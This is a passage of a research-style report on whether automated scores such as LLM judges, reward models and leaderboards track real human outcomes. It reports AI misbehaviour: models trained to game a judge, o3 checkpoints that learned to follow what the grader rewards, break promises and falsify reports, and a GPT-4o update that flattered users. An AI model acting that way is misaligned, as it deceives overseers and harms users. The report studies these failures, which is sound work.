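| Rating of the replies' quality | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +0.61 |

Participants also trusted the approving version more. The other two experiments used written scenarios and found the same pattern, with larger effects on judgement. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the scenario, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

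A company choosing between the two versions by quality ratings would pick the approving one, but the other would be the better choice if the company wanted users to repair their relationships. This is only one pair of systems, though the result held in all three experiments, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

It is harder to say how much approval is too much. A person who did nothing wrong may have good reason not to apologise, and nobody checked who was at fault in the real conflicts. The experiments also had no neutral chatbot, so some of the gap may come from the disapproving one making people feel guilty.

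The experiments with people didn't include the 11 models, so it's unknown whether the models' approval scores would rank them by their effect on users. Two commercial models whose scores differ by ten points would probably differ much less in their effects than the two experimental versions did. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, though, the approving version endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do. The GPT-4o version in the 11-model comparison predates the update that OpenAI withdrew after complaints about flattery.

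### Why persuasiveness is a valid measure and a poor target

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared models directly by their effect on people. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked about a political issue with one of 19 models. Each model had instructions to argue for a particular position, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A model's persuasive effect is the difference in agreement between its participants and a control group.

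Larger models were more persuasive when all the models had the same training for conversation. Using ten times as much computing power for the initial training added about 1.8 points. The researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness among commercial models, which companies train in different ways. The table shows the four models from the last experiment.

| Model | Estimated training compute (GPT-4o = 1) | Persuasive effect |
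|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 1 | 11.8 points |
| GPT-4.5 | 5.5 | 10.5 points |
| Grok-3 | 12 | 9.1 points |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 1 | 8.6 points |

Five of the six pairs of models differ in compute, and in three of those five, the model with more compute moved voters less. Someone who picked the largest model, expecting it to move voters most, would have chosen the one that ranked third of four.

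The researchers' measure of persuasiveness is valid because they assigned people to models at random and recorded how much their opinions actually changed. For GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later. Choosing replies by a score that predicts persuasiveness can also make models more persuasive. The researchers trained a model to predict how far each possible reply would move someone's opinion, then had Llama models send the reply with the highest prediction. This raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 points.

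It also reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The trade-off was much larger between the two versions of GPT-4o. The newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The researchers checked 466,769 claims with a version of GPT-4o that could search the web, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

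The average conversation contained 5.6 checkable claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. In the most persuasive conditions, the average was 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. A person in one of those conversations would therefore encounter roughly six or seven inaccurate claims instead of one.

The falsehoods themselves don't seem to be what made the models persuasive. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but it was no more persuasive. Among models with the same conversational training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. The relation between persuasiveness and accuracy therefore depends on how a developer makes a model more persuasive, and comparing models of different sizes could hide the loss of accuracy from training specifically for persuasion.

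Even if every claim were true, persuasiveness would be a poor target for most purposes. The models argued for both left-wing and right-wing positions, and a model scores the same for moving someone towards a good policy as towards a bad one. A campaign might want the highest score, but a voter who asks a chatbot about a tax proposal presumably wants to understand it, and may be better off if their opinion doesn't change.

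The 2025 models are now old, and their accuracy figures may not apply to newer ones. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports later experiments that pitted AI against ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. The choice of target matters more as models become more persuasive.

### Counting manipulative tactics

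Developers could instead score how a model tries to persuade. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test at Google DeepMind, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants made choices about public policy, investments or food supplements. Some talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option, while others read cards with one-sided arguments.

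One version of the model was told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. The other had the same goal but was told not to deceive. In the policy conversations, an LLM judge found at least one such tactic in 30.3% of the first version's replies and 8.8% of the second's. Both versions changed more people's views than the cards did, and got more people to agree to sign a petition, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two versions in these effects.

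The manipulative version was more effective on some measures for investments and supplements, so the tactics may work better on some subjects than others. The judge didn't score those conversations. The experiment also compares only two sets of instructions for one model, so it can't establish how well the frequency of manipulative tactics would rank different models.

Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation harms people even when it fails, because it tries to get around their ability to reason. On that view, it is reasonable to minimise how often a model uses manipulative tactics, even if that frequency predicts changes of opinion badly. Persuasiveness, by contrast, captures changes of opinion well but is usually the wrong thing to maximise.

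### Empathetic replies and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks. The researchers asked them to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. Language models scored the chatbot's replies for empathy and other traits. Participants reported their loneliness on a 1-to-4 scale and their emotional dependence on the chatbot on a 1-to-5 scale.

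| Version | Replies scored as empathetic | Loneliness compared with text | Dependence compared with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 47% | – | – |
| Engaging voice | 43% | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| Neutral voice | 29% | −0.04 | −0.07 |

If more empathy and less loneliness are better, the automated score ranks the three versions in the opposite order to the loneliness results. It also reverses two of the three pairs for dependence. But the differences in loneliness are very small. Participants' loneliness scores at the start had a standard deviation of 0.77, so a difference of 0.04 is about a twentieth of a standard deviation, and the difference between the two voices is even smaller.

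The comparison also adjusts for how long people talked, which the version affected. Average use ranged from 4.4 minutes a day for text to 6.2 for the engaging voice. Among heavier users, the advantages of voice faded, and the neutral voice was associated with more problematic use and less time with other people than text was. A weakness of the empathy score is that it comes from real conversations, in which people may type about private troubles they wouldn't discuss aloud. That would give the text version more occasions to show sympathy.

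People who used ChatGPT for longer ended up lonelier and more dependent, even after adjusting for how lonely and dependent they were at the start. They chose how long to talk, so growing loneliness may have caused the extra use. In contrast, *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) found that more active days, sessions and minutes on Ash, a mental-health chatbot, predicted better functioning after four weeks. These measures explained at most about 2% of the differences in functioning, and people whom Ash helped may simply have kept using it. Three of the paper's four authors are affiliated with the company that makes Ash.

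Garg, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers*, trained a model called Carebot to support young people who look after a sick relative or friend. An LLM judge rated Carebot's replies better than the original model's in 85% of pairs, excluding ties. The researchers then had 90 young caregivers each use one of the two models.

Carebot's users more often found its replies too brief and too focused on practical advice, while users of the original model found it more emotional and less practical. The judge preferred Carebot by a large margin, but caregivers showed no clear preference. The judge may also have favoured Carebot for a reason unrelated to caregivers' needs, since the same language model had written Carebot's training conversations. The study recorded people's impressions after a chat, so it can't show which version left them better off.

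### Why few studies rank many models on later outcomes

None of these experiments ranks many models by an outcome a week or more after people used them. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 19 models on immediate changes of opinion, but their estimate of how much of the change remained after a month covers only GPT-4o. Fang and colleagues measured outcomes after four weeks but tested only one model, in three forms. ImpactBench has scores for ten models, but it did not measure outcomes in real users.

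The outcome measures are often weak as well. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would make amends but didn't check whether they did. Fang and colleagues relied on self-reported loneliness and dependence, and had no group without a chatbot, so they can't tell whether using a chatbot was better than not using one. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve people's well-being, proposes following up with consenting users days or weeks later, and using established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale.

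The main obstacle is probably the number of participants needed. Suppose a tutoring company wants to compare models by students' marks in an unaided exam, and that marks vary as much as they did in the Turkish school, with a standard deviation of 27.7. It would need about 410 students per model, or nearly 2,500 for six models, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5.4 marks, the size of the harm GPT Base did. If good models differ by half as much, it would need almost 10,000 students for six models. Adjusting for earlier grades would reduce these numbers, but assigning whole classes to models and losing students before the exam would increase them.

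Some of the models would be out of date by the time the results arrived. The company could instead use cheaper tests to choose two models, then compare them with each other and with its current teaching method. It would still need several hundred students in each group, and it wouldn't learn whether one of the four rejected models would have taught students more.

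## Experiments that select or train models on a score

Developers use scores to rank finished models, to choose among a model's replies, and to train new models. A score that matched human judgments beforehand may stop matching them once developers use it to choose replies or train models. Every score overrates some replies. If those replies are rare, they barely affect a model's average score, but a program that searches for high scores will find them.

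Suppose the support company wants better replies from the chatbot it has chosen. It shows people pairs of replies, asks which is better, and trains a **reward model** to predict their answers. The reward model gives each reply a number, r, and the usual formula for the chance that people prefer reply 1 to reply 2 is

e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

A reply that scores one point higher should therefore win 73% of the time.

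The company can use the reward model in two ways. In **best-of-n selection**, which doesn't change the chatbot, the chatbot writes n replies to each question and a program sends the customer the one with the highest reward. In **reinforcement learning**, the chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a training program adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Each round starts from the chatbot that the previous round produced, so the chatbot can become very different from the original.

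### How over-optimisation develops

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), OpenAI researchers measured the effect of both methods using models from the GPT-3 family. They used d to measure how far a method had moved the model's replies from the original ones, where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the two sets of replies. The KL divergence is zero if both sets have the same probabilities and grows as the probabilities move apart. For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 16 replies gives a d of 1.35.

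The true reward starts at zero for the original model and then follows a different curve for each method:

best-of-n: true reward = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d(a − b × log d)

Here a sets how quickly the reward rises at first, and b sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Both values depend on the method and the reward model. If a is 1 and b is 0.2, the reward from best-of-n selection peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2.5 and falls back to its starting level at d = a/b = 5. The formula for the KL divergence gives the number of replies needed to reach a given d.

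| Replies per question | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| About 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| About 200 billion | 5 | 0 |

With these values, 16 replies give about four fifths of the greatest possible gain, and no company could generate enough replies to lose it all. The reward model's own score keeps rising even after the gain starts to shrink, so a company that watched only that score would miss the decline.

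Reinforcement learning can go much further. In its formula, the gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at e^(a/b), about 2.7 times as far out. In the experiments, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so by this formula a training run about 2.7 times as long as the best one would lose the whole gain.

If the reward model's errors were bell-curve noise, they would only slow the rise in the true reward. The fall therefore suggests that the reward model makes rare, very large errors or overvalues features such as length. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 replies, and it then accurately predicted results for up to 60,000.

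Larger reward models and more training data helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models did little better than chance. Penalizing the model for moving away from the original, a common safeguard, had the same effect as stopping training earlier, though the researchers thought this might depend on their settings.

The "true" reward in these experiments came from a reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels. This let them easily check the outcome as often as they liked. But all the reward models had the same architecture, and if they shared a fault, such as scoring confident answers too highly, the curves wouldn't show it. The large model also always labelled the higher-scoring reply as better, while people are inconsistent. Curves based on real people's judgments could well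 turn down sooner.

### Whether a more accurate reward model trains a better model

A developer choosing among several reward models has a similar problem to the company with six chatbots. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts how useful the model is. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most with one good reply and three bad ones. The score is mainly the share of prompts on which the reward model rates the good reply highest.

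In best-of-n selection, reward models with higher scores generally picked better replies, with a correlation of 0.87 between a model's score and the quality of its picks. The language model Tulu 3 8B wrote 16 replies to each question from seven other benchmarks, covering subjects such as maths, coding and factual knowledge, and each of 113 reward models selected the replies it rated highest.

Reinforcement learning gave a different result. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks beforehand, with each of 17 reward models. The weakest reward models produced worse results than the others, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced models that averaged around 60 on the nine tasks.

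Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse than this and often failed to improve Tulu at all. The researchers had built them from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of Tulu, although both models come from the same base model. A developer who took the top scorer could therefore have wasted the training run. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the top scorer's training recipe to one's own model.

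A plausible reason for the difference between the two methods is that reinforcement learning changes the replies more. Picking the best of 16 only requires a reward model to rank replies that the original model already writes. Reinforcement learning produces new kinds of reply, and a benchmark of ordinary replies can't test how the reward model will score them. But this doesn't explain why the reward model's family matters so much.

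All these outcomes are benchmark results. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained language models with different reward models and had visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on the resulting models. Among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce language models that did worse in the votes.

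Training a language model for every reward model is expensive, so comparisons like this usually cover few reward models, and a negative correlation could be partly due to chance. But Malik and colleagues found another sign of a problem with the original benchmark. The reward models they had trained themselves ranked in about the same order on the old and new versions, while the rankings of other developers' models were less consistent. Other developers may have tuned their reward models to the old version, which would be an example of Goodhart's law.

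Votes are also an imperfect measure of outcomes, since preference training in PRISM-X raised flattery along with people's ratings. Frick and colleagues had reward models choose among up to 32 answers to questions with checkable solutions, so that the measure didn't depend on taste. On a coding benchmark, many reward models chose worse answers on average when given more options.

An average accuracy can hide this weakness. The reward model internLM2-7B-Reward picked the correct answer from a pair 60% of the time across five subjects but only 44% of the time in coding, which is worse than choosing at random.

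### Choosing the top scorer can be enough

Over-optimisation can happen without training. In *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026), an AI agent wrote programs that find DNA motifs, the short patterns that certain proteins bind to. A quick test on 15 proteins scored each program, and a fuller test on 53 proteins later checked how good the programs were. Both tests measure how well a program distinguishes DNA that a protein binds from other DNA. Neither is a human measure, so the study is evidence about what selection does to scores, but not about whether people benefit.

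Smith collected programs that the agent had written in single, independent attempts, one set for each of two versions of the instructions. Across most of the programs, a higher quick score went with a higher full score. This pattern stopped at a quick score of about 0.87, where the program with the highest quick score in the first set proved defective on the fuller test. No agent had revised that program to raise its score, so choosing by the quick score was enough to select a defective program.

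A larger pool makes this failure more likely. The first set had 114 programs. Drawing 15 of them at random and keeping the one with the highest quick score would select the defective program 13% of the time. The chance would rise to 50% with 57 draws and 100% with all 114. In Smith's simulations on this set, the chosen program's full score fell as the pool grew. The second set contained no such program, and the chosen program's full score rose with the size of the pool and then levelled off. A single bad program accounts for the difference, so the study shows that this failure can happen but provides little evidence of how often it does.

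Repeated revision did more damage. In one run, an agent kept rewriting its program to raise the quick score, and the full score of successive versions rose from 0.816 to 0.844, then fell to 0.699. The program with the highest full score, 0.882, came from a run whose quick score never went above 0.836, so anyone choosing by the quick score would have missed it. That program's result was also partly luck, since two more runs with the same set-up reached only 0.805 and 0.702.

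### Training dialogue models against an LLM judge

An experiment with people as the final check produced a more extreme failure. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation. A model that predicted this well would make a better simulated user.

The researchers compared two training goals. For the first, an LLM judge compared the model's line with what the person had said, and gave up to one point each for similar meaning and completeness. For the second, training directly raised the probability that the model gave to the person's actual line. They tried each goal with and without letting the model write out its reasoning first.

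Two annotators then compared each model's lines with the real ones in 100 conversations and chose the more appropriate line, without knowing which was which. If a model wrote as well as the people in the conversations, the annotators would choose its line about half the time.

| Training | Final judge score (out of 2) | Log-probability of real lines (higher is better) | Wins against real lines |
|---|---|---|---|
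| None | – | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge, no reasoning | About 1.4 | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge, with reasoning | About 1.8 | −10.2 | 0% |
| Real lines, no reasoning | – | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Real lines, with reasoning | – | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge's scores rose steadily during training, but the resulting models never won a comparison, while the untrained model won more than a third. Another automated score, the log-probability of the real lines, comes directly from what people said. It ranked the five models as the annotators did, apart from the tie at the bottom. The 2.5-point gap between the two best models is too small to mean much with 100 conversations.

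The models had learned to write long monologues full of reassurance and needless questions. Some repeated earlier lines word for word or offered several alternative replies in brackets, presumably because one might match the real line. When the researchers filtered out the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, other tricks appeared.

The researchers had earlier compared Claude Opus 4.5's scores with people's on 50 conversations that people had scored. The correlation was more than 0.5 for meaning and completeness but only about 0.35 for intention and style, so they dropped intention and style as criteria. Claude was too expensive to use as the judge in training. They used Qwen2.5-3B instead because its scores had a correlation of more than 0.5 with Claude's.

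That is weak evidence that Qwen agreed with people, because two correlations of about 0.5 don't guarantee any correlation between Qwen and people. Even a better result would have applied only to ordinary lines, because training had not yet produced the monologues.

Gandhi and colleagues used the same small model as both the judge and the model being trained, which probably made the judge unusually easy to fool. All the tricks they found worked less well on Claude. A stronger judge would therefore help, but a developer should also have people read samples during training, because the training score can't show when the model is fooling the judge.

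### Models that learn what the grader rewards

Training can also produce a model that behaves well only when the context suggests that good behaviour will be rewarded. This is harder to notice than strange monologues, because tests that reward good behaviour give such a model the same score as one that would behave well anyway.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart. They took checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the automated grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. None of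 the documents described how an AI behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

Using two opposed preferences solved a problem from earlier trials. When documents described only one party's preference, a model could infer that everyone else shared it and might then follow the grader's preference to please users.

Each copy then did a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it couldn't finish the task without that tool. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

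| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward honesty | Grader said to reward finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 24% | 40% |
| Late in training | 9% | 87% |

The late checkpoint looks more honest than the early one in the first column and much less honest in the second. Each figure comes from about 300 attempts, so chance can't explain the reversal. An honesty benchmark might therefore rank two models in either order, depending on what they have learned about how such tests are scored. On a second task, where the model could succeed only by falsifying regulatory reports, the late checkpoint was also much more sensitive than the early one to what the grader was said to reward.

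Højmark and colleagues ran the same kind of test on harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across four checkpoints and 14 coding tests, the models increasingly followed the grader's preference over those of users, OpenAI's leaders or a fictional EU law. Their choices changed much less when the documents set two of the other parties against each other, so the shift was specific to the grader's preference, although it was weaker and less consistent on some tests.

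Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

The researchers also tested the method on three models, which they had trained to please the grader, OpenAI's leaders and users, respectively. It identified the first two correctly, but on three of four tests it showed the third slightly preferring the grader. The researchers think this model had learned its role poorly, but the method may be biased towards the grader. The rise during o3's training is therefore better evidence than the level at any one checkpoint.

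Safety training might reduce the effect in released models, but the experiment can't show by how much. A buyer still has some reason to prefer evidence from ordinary use to evidence from recognizable tests, because a chatbot that keeps its promises in a test-like transcript may break them when a customer wants a refund.

### Calibrating a judge and auditing each candidate

One remedy is to keep the cheap judge but regularly compare it with a measure that people trust more. Landesberg and Narayan set out a procedure for this, which they call Causal Judge Evaluation. For the support company, it would work as follows:

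1. Give every candidate the same tickets and have the judge score all the replies.
2. Obtain trusted labels for a random sample of the current chatbot's replies, perhaps 5% to 25% of them.
3. Fit a curve that converts a judge's score into the trusted label it predicts. The curve can take account of reply length, so that the judge's liking for long replies doesn't carry over.
4. Apply the curve to every reply and average the predictions for each candidate.
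5. Audit each candidate by obtaining trusted labels for 50 to 200 of its own replies. If the labels are on average clearly higher or lower than the predictions, fit a new curve for that candidate or don't rely on its estimated quality.

The margin of error has to include the uncertainty in the curve. The usual 95% intervals computed from raw judge scores contained the true value in none of 50 repetitions. Intervals computed with the curve and a suitable bootstrap contained it about 95% of the time.

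Landesberg and Narayan tested the procedure on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five systems. Three systems used the same Llama model, one with a different prompt and one as a repeat run. The fourth was a larger Llama model, and the fifth gave deliberately unhelpful answers. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5, which costs about 16 times as much, provided the trusted labels.

Pairwise accuracy averaged 94% across different numbers of prompts and labels, a modest improvement on the uncorrected judge's 90.9%. It reached 99% in the best case, which used all the prompts and had labels for 5% of them, at about a fourteenth of the cost of having GPT-5 label everything. Four of the ten pairs included the unhelpful system, which should be easy to rank. If both methods always ranked those four correctly, the correction raised accuracy on the other six from about 85% to 91%.

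The audit flagged the unhelpful system, whose quality the curve overestimated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, although this error didn't change its rank. The other three candidates passed. In a separate coding test, the audit also detected that GPT-4o-mini overrated its own programs by 0.065.

GPT-5 provided the trusted labels in the main test, so the 94% and 99% measure how well a cheap model can predict an expensive one, not how well it can predict people. The judge and the source of the labels also came from the same company, and the audit can't detect a fault that both share, such as overrating polished but useless replies.

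An audit also needs many more labels when candidates differ only slightly. If the differences between individual labels and predictions have a standard deviation of 0.3, an audit of 100 replies has an 80% chance of detecting an average error of about 0.08. An error of 0.02 could easily put two good chatbots in the wrong order, and detecting it with the same probability would take nearly 1,800 labels for each candidate. Because an audit checks only the average, a judge that overrates replies about refunds and underrates replies about deliveries could also pass.

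The sample for the curve also has to be representative. A company that labels only the replies customers complained about would not have such a sample. In a separate comparison, Landesberg and Narayan lowered the share of positive labels in the sample from about 51% to 30%, and the curve's estimates were 0.14 too low. The simpler correction, which uses a judge's sensitivity and specificity, stayed accurate, but with a matched sample its margin of error was nine times as wide as the curve's.

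A developer who trains a chatbot against the corrected score can still over-optimise it. Training may push the judge's scores above any in the labelled sample, where the curve is flat and gives better and worse replies the same corrected score. The developer therefore needs new labels for each round of training.

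## Records from deployed products and public leaderboards

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. The update had done well in automated tests and test users had favoured it, so a model can do well on several measures and still be bad for people.

### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company checks updates in four ways before release. Automated tests cover maths, coding, chat and personality. Safety tests mainly check for direct harm by malicious users. Staff who know the model's intended behaviour talk with it at length. Finally, in an A/B test, OpenAI gives the update to a small number of users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers and how they use the product.

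This update generally did well in automated tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some staff testers were uneasy about its tone and style, and some felt its behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI's researchers had discussed the risk of flattery, but the release process had no test for it. The company launched the update despite the staff testers' unease because users in the A/B test had responded well.

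The A/B test was not fully independent of the update's training, which had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The test used the same kind of rating as evidence that the update was good. Each of the update's changes had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check, and that user ratings probably made the shift toward flattery worse.

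An average rating can also hide much worse replies to a few people, just as an average grade can rise while replies to hard tickets get worse. People in a crisis might approve of replies that harm them, in which case analyzing their ratings separately would also miss the problem.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By OpenAI's description, the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article, reports that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger when asked by someone pretending to have an eating disorder. By Sunday, OpenAI could see problems with the model's behaviour, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

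OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's earlier and shorter account, blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The later account announces several changes to the release process:

- Faults in behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even if the A/B test looks good.
- Tests for flattery become part of the process.
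- Some updates go first to volunteers who give direct feedback.
- The opinions of staff testers count for more.

The new flattery tests should help with this fault, but they can't detect faults that nobody has thought to test for. Giving more weight to staff testers' opinions might catch those. It's hard to know how much weight their opinions deserve, because OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If they have doubts about half of all updates, their doubts about this one were only weak evidence of a problem.

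The episode also can't show how much harm the update did. The A/B test compared ratings and usage, but nobody has published a comparison of how users of the two versions fared afterwards. Complaints are a poor substitute because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. If only one in a million had posted an alarming reply, there would have been 500 posts. The experiments on flattery by Cheng and colleagues are better evidence that an approving chatbot can worsen people's behaviour.

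### A bank's support chatbots

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) gives a more encouraging example. It describes how the bank Nubank developed a chatbot for customers whose payment card hasn't arrived. An LLM judge checked conversations for five kinds of failure, such as mishandling a replacement card or writing too much. The team used the results to discard unpromising versions, and tried ten others on real customers, starting each at 1% of traffic.

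Three analysts labelled sample conversations, and an automated procedure rewrote the judge's instructions so that its verdicts would match the majority's. Even then, the judge was right in only 73% to 89% of unseen cases on the four criteria with published results. With earlier instructions written by hand, it was right only 69% of the time on one criterion, less than the 78% it would have scored by always giving the more common verdict.

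The outcome measures were the share of customers who resolved their problem without a human agent and a satisfaction score. For the score, the bank asked customers immediately after the conversation how likely they were to recommend the service. Versions with fewer failures tended to do better on both measures. Gupta and colleagues call the correlation strong but give no coefficient. The table compares some of these versions with two of the bank's other chatbots.

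| Chatbot | Change in failure rate (percentage points) | Change in satisfaction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Card delivery, versions 8 and 10 | About −20 to −25 | About +37 |
| Card delivery, version 6 | Almost none | Almost none |
| Debt management | −3.5 | +40 |
| Credit limits | −15 and −11 on two criteria | +4.5 |

The score was a good guide to satisfaction within the card-delivery product, but not across products. Of the three successful projects, the debt chatbot had the smallest reported improvement in failure rate but the largest gain in satisfaction. The judges used different criteria for each product, so the failure rates aren't strictly comparable. This is a good reason not to assume that the same change in score will bring the same change in satisfaction in another product.

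Even for card delivery, the evidence is mostly about large improvements. The original chatbot could only look up general information or transfer the customer to a human. Later versions could track the card and order a new one, and almost any sensible score would have reflected that. It is much harder to tell whether the judge could pick the better of two versions that both have these abilities. Weak versions were also discarded beforehand, so nobody knows how many of them customers would have liked.

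In the one comparison between models, the GPT-5 version failed less often than the GPT-4.1 version on every criterion except conciseness, and it also did better with customers. GPT-5 didn't look up a customer's details before answering unless told to, so the team had first needed to add an instruction. Scored without that instruction, the model would have looked worse than it was. This is weak evidence because it covers only one pair of models.

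A chatbot can also raise its satisfaction score by passing difficult customers to human agents, because the bank measures satisfaction with each separately. That can't easily explain the card-delivery result, since the share of customers who managed without a human agent rose by 29 percentage points.

### Headlines that a judge liked

Schultzberg used the Upworthy Research Archive for a public test of the rule for deciding whether to ship, test or drop a change. The archive contains 32,487 experiments in which a news website showed visitors different headlines for the same article. Schultzberg started with 4,873 of these, excluded experiments that had too few views or came from a period when the site's random assignment had failed, and kept one headline change from each of the remaining 183.

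GPT-4o-mini rated every headline five times, from 0 to 100, on how clearly it told readers what they would get without holding back the point to make them click. The change in this rating was the score, and the change in the share of visitors who clicked was the outcome. After correction for noise, the R² was 0.023 (a correlation of about 0.15), so changes in the rating accounted for about 2% of the variation in the effect on clicks. Under the bell-curve assumption, ranking two headline changes by this score would give the right order about 55% of the time.

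Noise explains little of this weakness. About 93% of the observed variation in ratings and 74% in clicks reflected real differences, so even without correcting for noise, R² would have been about 68% of its true value. More likely, the judge and the visitors were responding to different things. For example, a headline that gives away the whole story is clear but leaves less reason to click.

Because the relationship is so flat, even a big rise in the rating barely changes the predicted effect on clicks. To bring the risk of a useless or harmful change down to 10%, the rating would have to rise by 134 points, but the largest possible rise is 100. Under the rule, all 183 changes therefore had to go to an A/B test. Schultzberg also looked separately at ten types of change, such as headlines that added or dropped a certain feature. Each type had 9 to 27 examples, and none showed a clear relationship.

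The result is weak evidence of how well a good score predicts the effects of changing a chatbot. Schultzberg chose a judge that measured clarity when the outcome was clicks, while a support company would have its judge check whether problems were solved. A new headline also changes only one line, which a visitor reads once, while a new model changes every reply, along with speed, length and the mistakes it makes. A new model can therefore affect customers in more ways that a score doesn't capture, which could make its effects harder to predict. But differences between models can be larger than those between headlines, which makes them easier to detect.

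The archive contains many randomised comparisons that measure the same outcome, which most AI companies lack. It shows that the rule can detect and reject a useless score. A company that had only checked whether GPT-4o-mini judged clarity as people do might have found excellent agreement and started choosing headlines by the model's clarity judgments.

### Online shops

Online shops have many more such comparisons, because they constantly adjust which products they show. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (Wilm and Normann, 2025) describes an experiment at the German retailer OTTO in which one recommendation model served several groups of customers, each with a different balance of automated scores. Sharing a model meant that the groups differed less in other respects than they would have with separately built models. Some of the scores moved in line with how often people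 clicked, how often they bought after clicking, and how many items the shop sold.

*How Well Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models* compares 114 pairs of search systems at Amazon. For each pair, Amazon merges the two systems' results into one list, and the system whose results lead to more purchases wins. Each customer sees results from both systems, so differences between customers matter less. The researchers can then count how often the system with the better automated score wins. This method would be hard to use for chatbots because a company can't merge two models' replies into one conversation.

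These outcomes also only partly measure benefit to users. They may be exactly the right measure for a shop, which wants sales, but a customer who buys three unsuitable lamps and returns two has raised the number of items sold without being better off. Engagement with a chatbot is an even less reliable sign of benefit, so a strong link between a score and engagement doesn't justify choosing the top-scoring model.

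### The best of many tries on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by people's votes, so its ranking is a human measure. But developers use it as a target, and buyers use it as a ready-made score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of 2 million contests among 243 models and found that some companies tested many versions privately and published only one. In the period before Meta released Llama 4, it had 27 private versions on the site and Google had 10.

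The highest of many noisy scores is usually above that model's true strength, because a model tends to come first through luck as well as strength. Suppose a vendor tests ten versions whose true strengths average 1,200 points, and each version's score has a standard error of 10 points, which is about what 1,000 votes against well-matched opponents would give. The table shows the average result of picking the top scorer.

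| | Ten identical versions | Ten versions that really differ (standard deviation 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the top version | 1,215 | 1,222 |
| Its true strength | 1,200 | 1,211 |
| Overstatement | 15 | 11 |

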